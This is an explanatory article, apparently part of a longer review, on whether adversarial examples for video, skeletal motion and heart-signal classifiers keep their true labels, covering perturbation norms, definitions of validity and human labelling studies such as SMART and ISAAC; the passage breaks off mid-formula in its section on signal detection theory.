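# When an adversarial example keeps its label: human and model-based judgements for video, motion and time series

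## Adversarial examples, labels and the data of motion

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning system that someone has altered on purpose so that the system gives a wrong answer. The textbook cases are photographs. A program that correctly identifies a panda in a picture may identify it as something else after the picture's pixels are changed by amounts too small to see. Researchers have since made adversarial examples from video, recordings of body movement and sensor signals such as heart traces. In all of these cases, the program's answer is wrong only if the altered input still deserves its original label. Hardly anyone questions whether the panda picture does, but the answer can be far from obvious for a gesture or a heartbeat.

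### Classifiers and the attacks on them

The systems concerned are classifiers, programs that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. Most of them are neural networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write such a network as a function $F$ that takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns one number per class. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities. The classifier's label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest output. The correct label is $C^*(x)$, which may differ from $C(x)$.

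NTU60, a public collection of more than 56,000 recordings sorted into 60 actions, has a class called "standing up". For a recording of someone getting up from a chair, this class is the original label, meaning the one on file for the unaltered input. If an attacker shifts the recorded body positions slightly and runs the classifier again, the class it outputs is the after-attack label. Wang, He and colleagues (2021) attacked a range of action classifiers this way in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, and found that one of them tended to confuse "standing up" with "wear a shoe".

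An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered input $x'$ any label except the right one, so $C(x') \neq C^*(x)$. For the person leaving the chair, "wear a shoe", "jump" or any other wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label $t$ that the attacker picked beforehand, so $C(x') = t$. If the attacker wanted "wear a shoe", then "jump" is a failure. Wang and colleagues call untargeted attacks "anything-but" and targeted attacks "specified", and the targeted ones are harder. With target labels drawn at random, their method still succeeded in more than 70% of cases on average, but the difficulty depends heavily on the pair of actions. Turning "running" into "squat" without anyone noticing is harder than turning "clapping over the head" into "raising two hands", which takes very little visible change.

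The clapping case is easy because the two actions are similar, but that similarity also makes it suspect. If the alteration keeps the hands from meeting, the altered recording may show a person raising two hands, in which case the classifier is right. The formula for an untargeted attack doesn't rule this out, because it compares the new answer with $C^*(x)$, the correct label of the *unaltered* recording, and doesn't include $C^*(x')$, the correct label of the altered one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, does state the missing condition when it describes attacks on images, saying that people still recognise the original class when the model switches to the attacker's. Researchers seldom ask people, though. They usually limit the size of the change and assume that people would still recognise the original class.

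### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures a change as a single figure, computed by subtracting the original list of numbers from the altered one and combining the differences. Here is the person's hip height, in centimetres, in four successive frames as they begin to rise, before and after a small alteration.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 51 | 53 | 56 |
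| Altered | 50 | 51.3 | 53 | 55.6 |
| Change | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many dimensions as there are numbers: square the changes, add them, take the root.

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{0^2 + 0.3^2 + 0^2 + (-0.4)^2} = \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5 \text{ cm}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign, and pays no attention to the others:

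$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max(0,\ 0.3,\ 0,\ 0.4) = 0.4 \text{ cm}$$

The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank two changes differently by size. Raising all four heights by 0.25 cm again gives an L2 norm of 0.5, but the L-infinity norm drops to 0.25.

A size limit, written epsilon (ε), is a cap on one of these figures. The altered series in the table is just within a limit of ε = 0.4 cm under L-infinity but exceeds the same limit under L2, so a value of ε means little without its norm and units. Colour values in pictures are usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store each value in 8 bits, giving 256 levels in steps of 1/255, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by the full eight steps gives an L2 norm of about 12. Changing one pixel of a greyscale picture from white to black gives an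 L2 norm of 1 and the largest possible L-infinity norm.

### Three kinds of recording

A video is a sequence of frames, each a grid of pixels with three colour values per pixel. A 224-by-224 frame therefore contains 150,528 numbers, and three seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains about 13.5 million. An attacker can change all the frames or only a few, which NIST calls dense and sparse attacks respectively.

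Skeletal motion data leaves out the picture and records the body's pose in each frame as the 3D positions of a few dozen joints. Wang and colleagues use a standard skeleton of 25 joints, which gives 75 coordinates per frame, and they say a skeletal motion usually has fewer than 100 degrees of freedom, meaning numbers that can vary independently. The same three seconds shrink to 6,750 numbers. Unlike pixels, joint positions are constrained by the bones between them, so a forearm should stay the same length from frame to frame, although tracking errors make it vary slightly in real recordings. The datasets differ considerably in size and recording method. MHAD has 659 recordings of 11 actions, with joint positions worked out from markers on the performers. HDM05 has 2,337 recordings of 130 actions by five people. NTU60 was recorded with the Kinect, a depth-sensing camera.

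Sensor signals are even simpler. A heart trace, or electrocardiogram, records the voltage between electrodes on the skin. At 300 readings a second, ten seconds of one channel is a list of 3,000 numbers. People see such a signal as a line on a chart, and most could not say what it shows.

In all three, the order of the numbers in time carries information, and with skeletal motion one can extract it by subtraction. Velocity is the change in position from one frame to the next, divided by the time between frames, and acceleration is the change in velocity treated the same way:

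$$v_t = \frac{q_{t+1} - q_t}{\Delta t}, \qquad a_t = \frac{v_{t+1} - v_t}{\Delta t} = \frac{q_{t+2} - 2q_{t+1} + q_t}{\Delta t^2}$$

Here $q_t$ is the position in frame $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. The original hip heights are 50, 51, 53 and 56 cm. If the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the differences of 1, 2 and 3 cm give velocities of 10, 20 and 30 cm per second. The velocity rises by 10 cm per second from each interval to the next, so both accelerations are 100 cm per second squared. Because calculating acceleration involves dividing by the square of the short time step, a tiny shift in position can cause a large change in acceleration, which viewers see as jitter.

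### How a small norm came to mean "no visible difference"

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class. They called the result an error because they assumed that, for images, a "small perturbation cannot change the object category". This assumption is hard to dispute for changes as small as theirs. On the image classifier AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

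The L-infinity limit has a slightly different origin. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that because an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, a sensible classifier should not react to a change too small for the file format to keep. That gives epsilon a principled but very small value. For handwritten digits, however, they set ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full range, because each pixel is more or less ink or no ink and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. This second argument is about legibility rather than invisibility, but the paper uses the same symbol for both limits.

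Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from inputs that are altered within a set limit and keep their original labels. They noted that a rule copying labels from nearby points takes the place of a human labeller here. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work suggesting that the norms used to limit such alterations reasonably approximate how different two images look to people. They added that no norm is perfect and left the search for a better measure to others.

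By 2018 the approximation had become a convention. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers that followed what they call the standard rules: start from a random example, allow any change with a norm up to epsilon, and score the classifier by how often its answer differs from the starting point's label. They grant that a sufficiently small change is indistinguishable from no change, but argue that the norm is otherwise a poor match for human vision. Few people would notice a picture shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most pictures the norm of that change is large. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have any reason to.

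A perturbation can also be small in norm yet change a great deal for the viewer. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of erasing a few important edges. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) says that closeness in norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural experiment compared several norms and other measures with people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different, and none of them matched. The convention persists in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which opens with pairs of inputs that look identical to the human eye and expresses this, "mathematically speaking", as a very small norm.

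### What people notice in altered photographs

For years the usual L-infinity limit in image work has been 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people notice alterations up to that size. They recruited 330 participants online and showed each one 50 bird photographs, consisting of ten pictures in a clean version and in versions altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants said whether each photograph had been altered. They missed most of the changes at 1/255 and 2/255, but caught a majority of the changes at 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255.

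The participants knew to look for alterations. Before starting, they had seen a clean picture beside a heavily altered one, then another clean picture beside a barely altered one. Each bird also appeared five times, so attentive participants could compare the versions. The percentages cover only altered pictures, and a participant who answered "altered" every time would score 100%, so the results need to be compared with the rate of false alarms on clean pictures. Even so, forewarned amateurs spotted four in five alterations made within the limit, which suggests that the limit does not reliably make alterations invisible.

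Other trials found different thresholds. With photographs of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that viewers were at chance at 4/255 and about 61% correct at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew they were looking for alterations flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at a limit of 8 steps, and 42% at 16. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, ten participants each looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at the 16-step limit, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. These rates varied nearly threefold with the same limit and the same viewers, so visibility must depend on something the limit does not measure.

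People may respond to an adversarial change even when they think they see no difference. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an experiment in which people saw two subtly altered copies of one picture, neither of which looked anything like a cat, and had to choose the more cat-like. They typically felt they were choosing at random, yet they picked the copy altered towards "cat" reliably more often than chance.

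The people who viewed the hummingbird photographs did not have to name the bird. A photograph with visible speckle still shows a hummingbird, so a change that people notice may leave the label intact, while the clapping example suggests that a change nobody notices might alter it. Settling the label directly would require what *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) calls a "human oracle", someone who judges whether the content is still the same. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, defines the label as the one that human annotators choose most often. This works when ordinary people can interpret the data. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) points out that identifying the right class for tabular data, such as loan applications, takes an expert,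 and heart traces are surely closer to loan applications than to photographs in this respect.

When someone alters the joint positions in a recording of a person getting up from a chair, and the classifier labels it "wear a shoe", we need a way to decide whether the recording still shows someone standing up. People could watch the altered motion and say what they see. Their judgement could also be replaced by a limit on the size of the change, a distance measure designed for time series, or a model that has learned what natural movement looks like.

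## Four things meant by a valid adversarial example

If researchers call the altered recording of the person leaving the chair a valid adversarial example, they could mean that it still shows someone standing up, that nobody can tell it from the original, that it looks like a real recording, or that the change is small. Researchers often show one of these and write as if they had shown the others.

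### The four definitions

Let $x$ be the original recording, $x'$ the altered one and $y$ the original label. Label preservation needs a judge $J$, who assigns any recording to one of the classes or, if none of them fits, answers $\bot$ ("none of these"). Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a judge a labelling oracle. The altered recording keeps its label if

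$$J(x') = y.$$

Indistinguishability involves a comparison. Show people the original beside a second recording $z$, and let $D(x,z)$ be the share who report a difference. Some people will report differences between identical recordings, so the altered recording is indistinguishable if it does no worse than an exact copy:

$$D(x,x') = D(x,x).$$

People judge naturalness by looking at one recording on its own. Let $N(z)$ be the share who think $z$ is a real recording. Then $x'$ is natural if $N(x')$ is at least the average of $N$ over real recordings of the same kind. Smallness is the familiar condition $\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$, and it is the only one of the four that a computer can check without human judgements.

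Three changes to the "standing up" recording show how easily these come apart.

| Change | Small | Indistinguishable | Natural | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the whole skeleton one metre sideways | no | yes, if the display centres the skeleton | yes | yes |
| Shake every joint by a centimetre in alternate frames | yes | no | no | yes |
| Swap in a real recording of someone sitting down | no | no | yes | no |

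The sideways shift is also a problem in practice. *Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured each joint's distance from the centre of the body, partly because a skeleton can shift as a whole, which makes absolute distances misleading. A small, natural change can also make the recording's label wrong, as may happen when clapping hands stop just short of meeting.

Perfect indistinguishability is the exception, because people who cannot tell the altered recording from the original have no grounds for labelling the two differently. They will also find the two equally natural, though the original may not look very natural itself. Wang and colleagues, for example, left NTU60 out of their viewing tests because its recordings already jitter.

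The guarantee covers only the viewers tested, looking as closely as they did in the test. A cardiologist who measures the intervals on a heart trace may find a difference that others missed. Perfect indistinguishability is also hard to achieve. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) give the full results of the cat experiment that Google DeepMind described. They ran three versions with roughly 390 people each, no time limit, and changes of between 2 and 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. In all three, people's choices leaned towards the network's by a few percentage points, so the copies were not perfectly indistinguishable even though they felt alike.

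### Who decides the label

For an unaltered recording, the obvious authority on the label is the event itself, meaning what the performer did or what condition the patient has. Editing the file cannot change the event, so by this standard an edited recording keeps its label even if only noise remains. Alternatively, one could say that the edited file records no event. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, noted the same difficulty with photographs, since an altered picture probably corresponds to no real scene and its true class is therefore hard to determine. The difficulty goes away if someone performs the altered motion on camera. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, wanted their altered motions to be reproducible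 in this way.

For heart traces, the recorded event still determines the correct label, because people read the trace to learn about the patient. Someone with an irregular heartbeat still has one after an attacker edits the trace. If the edit removes every sign of the condition, a cardiologist and a good classifier will both correctly read the edited trace as normal but be wrong about the patient.

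Studies of photographs and motion mostly rely on human viewers, whose judgements depend on how long they can look. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as spider and snake. The changes to the pictures went up to 32 steps, four times the usual limit, and were large enough to notice. People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with pictures that had the same change added upside down, so the loss of image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. Many people mistook one altered spider for a snake. With unlimited time, people generally chose the original class.

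Hurried viewers label the picture a snake, as the attacked classifiers do, while unhurried viewers label it a spider, which matches the event, since the original was a photograph of a spider. Elsayed and colleagues ask whether they had fooled their participants or changed the true class, and they conclude from the unhurried viewers' label that they had fooled them. That conclusion would be weaker if the alteration also changed unhurried viewers' answers, and it does a little. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat-or-dog version, people still erred on 13.5% of the altered pictures, against 8.9% of those with the flipped change. Some of the original effect may therefore come from the alteration covering up parts of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues concede that anyone hoping to fool unhurried people will need a better source of truth than people's own labels.

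Their experiment is also why they define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, without requiring the change to be imperceptible. With that requirement, nobody could make one for people, because someone who sees a snake where there was a spider has perceived a change. Defining a mistake as a departure from human judgement would also rule out human mistakes. They give the example of checking whether a number is prime, which has a correct answer that hurried people are probably bad at finding.

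Expertise matters when classes are fine-grained. Elsayed and colleagues merged their image categories into six broad ones because few people can identify a Chesapeake Bay retriever. An ordinary viewer can confirm that an altered picture still shows a dog but can't reliably judge its breed. Motion collections have fine-grained classes too. HDM05 has one for walking sideways to the right with the feet crossing alternately in front and behind, and an untrained viewer could easily miss the footwork.

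Human judgements also depend on which answers people can choose from. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people choosing between labels actively rejected the network's label for only 3 of the 48 images in one experiment. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with the network fell to near chance when experimenters controlled for the images and the response options. People had apparently been making educated guesses from features such as colour. A viewer who picks "standing up" over "wear a shoe" might have picked "stretching" if it had been an option.

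A model can be used in place of all these people, at low cost and without fatigue, but one that could be trusted to label altered recordings correctly would already be the classifier that researchers are trying to build. Models of natural motion can test whether a recording is on-manifold, so they are better suited to judging its naturalness than its label.

### From a small change to a classifier's error

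The usual argument that an altered input exposes an error runs as follows.

1. The original $x$ has the label $y$.
2. The change is within the limit: $\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. No change within the limit alters the label.
4. The classifier gives $x'$ a label other than $y$.
5. So the classifier is wrong about $x'$.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. A computer can check premises 2 and 4 quickly. Premise 1 comes from the file and is usually safe. When Tramèr and colleagues showed people 100 unaltered handwritten digits, every rater gave the same answer on 98 of them. The remaining premise, premise 3, is a claim about the judge. Tramèr and colleagues identify it as the assumption underlying the standard definition.

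Premise 3 is also stronger than an attack needs. Showing that a classifier erred on one altered recording only requires that this particular change preserved the label, which researchers can check by asking people. Defences need the general claim, because adversarial training relies on it for every altered input it generates and a mathematical proof of robustness covers every input within the limit. Inspecting a few examples is therefore not enough for either.

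Whether premise 3 holds depends on how far the nearest input with a different label is. Tramèr and colleagues write this distance as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : J(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\},$$

the size of the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes the judge name another class. If the limit $\varepsilon$ is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, premise 3 is false for that input. A classifier that resists every change within such a limit will then make the opposite kind of error, keeping its answer when the right answer has changed. Researchers call these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. A classifier that still says "clapping" when the altered recording clearly shows someone raising two hands has made this error.

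In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers from which the picture can be recomputed exactly. Only a small part of the list, one number per class, determines the predicted class. They combined the class numbers from one picture with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. The resulting pictures looked like the second picture but received exactly the same outputs as the first across all 1,000 classes. The changes had no size limit, so they don't refute premise 3, but they do mean that an unchanged classifier output is no evidence that the true label is unchanged.

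### Changes that alter the label within the limit

Tramèr and colleagues tested premise 3 directly on handwritten digits. A program looked for the nearest digit of another class and moved the original towards it without exceeding an L-infinity limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new one.

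| Limit (0-to-1 scale) | Altered by | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

People could still read the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered within a limit of 0.25. With an only slightly looser limit of 0.3, someone trying to turn one digit into another succeeds about a quarter of the time.

One classifier in the study came with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the standard test digits were correct and would stay the same under any change up to 0.4. The classifier gave the original label to 96% of the 100 digits that the program had altered at that limit, but agreed with the human raters on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-altered digits. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the alterations had made that answer wrong for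 many of these digits.

Training a classifier to resist changes seems to make this worse. On the program's digits whose label had changed at 0.3, an ordinary classifier gave the new label 33% of the time, and one trained to resist changes of that size never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

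Handwritten digits are simple, and a few strokes separate a 3 from a 5. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a similar test on photographs of animals, with an L2 limit of 30. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, that is about 20 steps for every colour value. Random changes of this size do not affect what people see, and changes designed against an ordinary network had little effect. When the changes were designed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When those changes were aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. These are all brief looks, so the finding counts against premise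 3 for quick viewers but leaves open whether the premise holds for people who look longer.

The problem also occurs in attacks not designed to change the label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a check on 2,629 altered photographs that a leading classifier had got wrong. Using three human raters and the language model GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of them (28%) invalid. In some, the attack had made the original object imperceptible, and in others it had added something that looked like a different class. The raters all belonged to the research team. The proportion would probably be lower among altered photographs in general, because those that defeat a very good classifier are likely to be unusually hard cases.

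Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, offer a reason to expect this. They computed untargeted changes to the same picture with 270 different networks and averaged them, which cancelled much of the noise. The averaged change often showed a recognisable outline of the original object in reverse, as if the attack were erasing it. Shown only the averaged change, people picked the right class out of 20 about 81% of the time. Targeted attacks tended to add features of the new class instead. An attack that erases one object or draws another will change the label if the limit on the size of the change is high enough.

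A better distance than the norm might help rescue premise 3. Ideally, it would put every input closer to inputs of its own class than to any input of a different class. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label every new input correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. An imperfect distance can still be useful, as long as someone checks where it fails.

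### Clapping hands and borrowed legs

The attack that turns "clapping over the head" into "raising two hands" is especially hard to judge from skeletal data. A joint marks a point inside the hand, so the two hand joints stay a few centimetres apart even when the palms touch. Whether the recording shows a clap therefore depends on a small gap between the joints, or on the rhythm of the hands closing and parting.

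If the label depends on what the performer did, it stands, because the performer clapped. A viewer with time to look closely might follow the rhythm and agree, or might notice that the hands never meet. A viewer in a hurry would probably see two raised arms. Wang and colleagues asked people to choose between original and after-attack labels, but only for untargeted attacks, so their results don't cover this example. For now, "raising two hands" may well be a correct classification. The pair also shows why using one limit for a whole collection is risky, since a value of ε that is harmless for "running" may be more than enough to make a clap stop looking like a clap.

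Cao and colleagues present the reverse case. Their attack, ISAAC-N, replaces the lower body in a recording with one that is sitting, crouching, kneeling or half kneeling. The basic version does nothing else, and the attacker needs no access to the classifier. The change is very large by any norm, and anyone comparing the two recordings would see it at once. But someone who drinks water while kneeling is still drinking water, and Cao and colleagues argue that a sound classifier should still label it that way. Across six classifiers, the replacement alone caused errors in about 20% of cases on average, from around 5% for the most resistant classifier to over 30% for the least.

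The argument is convincing for "drinking water" but less so for the experiment as a whole, because Cao and colleagues drew their 500 recordings at random from NTU120, an extension of NTU60 in which most, but not all, actions involve the upper body. One of the classes is "standing up", and a recording of that action with the legs of a seated person arguably no longer shows anyone standing up. If the sample included such recordings, some of the apparent errors were not errors.

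Asking people to label the ISAAC-N recordings could have settled this, but Cao and colleagues report no such result. The label question in their user study concerned their other attack, ISAAC-K, which makes small changes to selected joints. For ISAAC-N they report only naturalness ratings, which did not differ significantly from those of unaltered recordings ($p = 0.06$, where 0.05 is the usual threshold). A result this close to the threshold is weak evidence that people found the two equally natural, and no evidence about the label. The claim that the altered recordings keep their labels rests on the argument about kneeling drinkers, which I find persuasive for upper-body actions but unproven for other actions.

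A size limit would exclude the kneeling drinker, even though its label probably still holds, and could easily allow the failed clap, whose label is in doubt.

### When an attacker needs to go unnoticed

ISAAC-N is useless to an attacker who must leave no visible trace, but it is not clear that many attackers face this requirement. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker may do. Some attackers must make a change that nobody can detect. Others must preserve the content of a given input, produce something that looks unsuspicious, or deliver a certain kind of content in any form, as spammers do. Some face no restriction, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone. These requirements correspond fairly well to indistinguishability, label preservation and naturalness. Smallness is not among them, because no attacker has a reason to care about a norm for its own sake.

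Gilmer and colleagues illustrate content preservation with a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. The audience must be able to follow the fight but will tolerate odd cropping or a large border because they are complicit. Other attackers have to look unsuspicious, such as people banned from a building who disguise themselves to get past both a face-recognition camera and the guards. In that case, the guards have no original to compare them with. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would strictly need an undetectable change, and as of 2018 they had not found a compelling one. They acknowledged that a less noticeable attack may work for longer and be easier to deny.

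Zheng and colleagues argue that stealth matters in surveillance. In their scenario, someone kicks a person in front of a camera while moving so that the classifier reports "drinking water". The system's operators would have people check it from time to time. If the kick looks like any other kick, these inspectors may blame the software for the mistake and not suspect the attacker of causing it.

This is a good reason for an attacker to care about human inspection, but it supports a weaker requirement than Zheng and colleagues' rule that people should find it difficult to tell the altered motion from the original. The inspectors in their scenario have no original to compare, because the attacker performed the motion only once. The kick has to look natural to them, and they will still recognise it as a kick. The attacker gains deniability, which Gilmer and colleagues had already acknowledged.

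In one attack that Cao and colleagues consider, the attacker intercepts the skeletal data on its way to the classifier. If the operator has kept the video, an inspector can compare it with the skeleton. The inspector would notice the attack immediately if one shows a person kneeling and the other standing, but would probably mistake a shift of a centimetre or two for tracking error.

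## How people are asked whether a motion keeps its label

Most people can tell what a moving stick figure seems to be doing, so researchers can test altered skeletal motions on ordinary viewers. Wang and colleagues designed three such tests for their attack, SMART, and later papers on other attacks, including *BASAR* (2021), reuse them. In the two studies described here, people chose the original label more than 90% of the time, but this isn't conclusive because they had only two labels to choose from.

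### The three tests

In Wang and colleagues' version, each clip lasts six seconds and participants can take as long as they like to answer.

| Test | What people see | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label choice | one altered motion | Which label best describes it? | original label, after-attack label |
| Naturalness | two altered motions together, played twice | Which looks more natural? | either motion, "cannot tell" |
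| Detection | the original on the left, and either an exact copy or the altered version on the right | Does the right one look different? | yes, no |

The label-choice test measures label preservation. The participant acts as the judge $J$, but can choose between only two classes and can't answer "none of these". Wang and colleagues also used the test to check that people can recognise actions from joints alone, since people who couldn't would answer at random.

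The naturalness test can only rank attacks, because every clip in it comes from one. Even clips from the top-ranked attack, SMART, might look nothing like real recordings. To test their small-change attack ISAAC-K, Cao and colleagues instead asked people to rate single motions from 1 to 5. Half of those motions were unaltered, so the ratings can show whether altered motions look as natural as real ones.

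The detection test measures whether people can tell an altered motion from its original, and the exact copies show how often they report a difference where there is none. For kicks, jumps and other fast movements, Wang and colleagues also played the clips at a third of their normal speed. In their version, Cao and colleagues showed people an altered motion beside its original, without saying which was which, and asked them to pick the real one. This combines two judgements, because participants have to see a difference and then decide which motion looks more real.

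### Choosing between two labels

Wang and colleagues recruited 41 people aged 18 to 37, 34 of them men. All were graduate students or staff trained in science or engineering, and some did research on human motion. Participants chose the original label in 93.32% of trials. The figure was 96.38% for MHAD, which has 11 actions, and 86.77% for HDM05, which the researchers had grouped into 60-odd classes. With so many classes, the label after the attack is more likely to be close to the original. If the overall figure is a plain average over trials, about two-thirds of the trials used MHAD, the easier collection.

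Cao and colleagues recruited 80 workers through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, all with approval rates of at least 95% on earlier jobs. They discarded answers given in under eight seconds, because every clip lasted at least that long. The workers labelled 10 unaltered motions and 60 altered ones, 10 from attacks on each of six classifiers. Cao and colleagues report that "almost all the subjects (92.5%)" chose the original label for the altered motions. Read literally, the figure could mean 74 of the 80 people, but the calculation below uses it as a share of answers.

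A participant who has no idea what a motion shows will still pick the original label half the time. Suppose that a share $r$ of the answers come from people who recognise the original action, and the rest are blind guesses. The share $c$ of answers that give the original label is then

$$c = r + \frac{1-r}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = 2c - 1.$$

Cao and colleagues' 92.5% becomes 85%. SMART's overall 93.32% becomes about 87%, and its 86.77% on HDM05 becomes 74%, which would mean people were guessing on about a quarter of those trials.

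This correction treats every wrong answer as an unlucky guess, but some may have been sincere. If nobody guessed, $r$ would equal $c$, and recognition would be higher than the corrected figure. It would also mean that in 7.5% of ISAAC-K's trials the viewer really saw the after-attack action, so for those viewers the label had changed and the classifier was right.

Some participants may also have thought that both labels fitted. According to *SMART* (2019), an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper, some people chose "jumping" when the attack had turned "hopping" into "jumping". A hop is a kind of jump, so "jumping" is arguably correct for the unaltered motion too. Participants who thought both labels were correct could not say so, and either choice would look like a clear decision.

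The opposite problem, where neither label fits, is probably more serious, because people may still choose "standing up" for a motion that now looks like stretching. Research on images suggests how large this effect can be. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed earlier experiments with 48 pictures that looked like nonsense to people but that a network labelled confidently. People agreed with the network 74% of the time when they chose between its label and one random alternative, but 10% of the time when they chose from all 48 labels.

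Correcting for guessing doesn't close this gap. With $k$ options the formula becomes $r = (kc-1)/(k-1)$, which gives 48% recognition in the two-label version and 8% in the 48-label version, for the same pictures. The formula corrects only for blind guessing, but people can also guess by ruling out the sillier label. The same paper reports a new experiment with ten of the pictures and four labels each. Agreement was 49.8% when the other three labels were random. When they were plausible, it was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For a picture of a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the plausible alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

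In the motion tests, the alternative label is the attacked classifier's output, which can be as far-fetched as "wear a shoe". The more absurd that label is, the more easily people can reject it, however much the attack has changed the motion. Offering the original label alongside the most similar labels in the dataset would be a harder test.

Neither study reports how often people chose the original label for unaltered motions. Cao and colleagues included ten such motions but give no separate result for them. Without this baseline, the attacks may seem to preserve labels less well than they do. If people also pick the right label for only 87% of HDM05's unaltered motions, SMART did not make the motions harder to label, and the errors come from the difficulty of reading stick figures.

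Averages over all trials also don't show how viewers judged individual motions. A score of 86.77% could mean that every motion confused a few people, or that most motions were clear and some had lost their label completely. Up to about 26% of the HDM05 motions could have had a majority for the after-attack label, if slightly more than half the viewers chose that label for those motions and everyone chose the original for the rest. The true figure is probably much lower, but confirming this would require results for each motion, like Tramèr and colleagues' results for each handwritten digit.

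### When people see no difference

In SMART's detection test, participants saw no difference in 81.9% of the altered motions (80.83% on HDM05 and 83.97% on MHAD). Wang and colleagues conclude that people "cannot spot any difference most of the time". The other 18.1% of answers were "changed", and how to interpret that figure depends on how often the same people answered "changed" when shown an exact copy.

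Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, models how viewers decide whether to report a change. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, apply it to people who overlook things in plain view. The theory assumes that viewers have some evidence for a change in each trial, and that the amount varies even when nothing has changed. They answer "changed" when the evidence passes a threshold they set themselves, called the criterion. Cautious viewers set it high, so they raise few false alarms but miss many real changes.

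The measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the gap between the average evidence from altered motions and the average evidence from exact copies, in units of the spread:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

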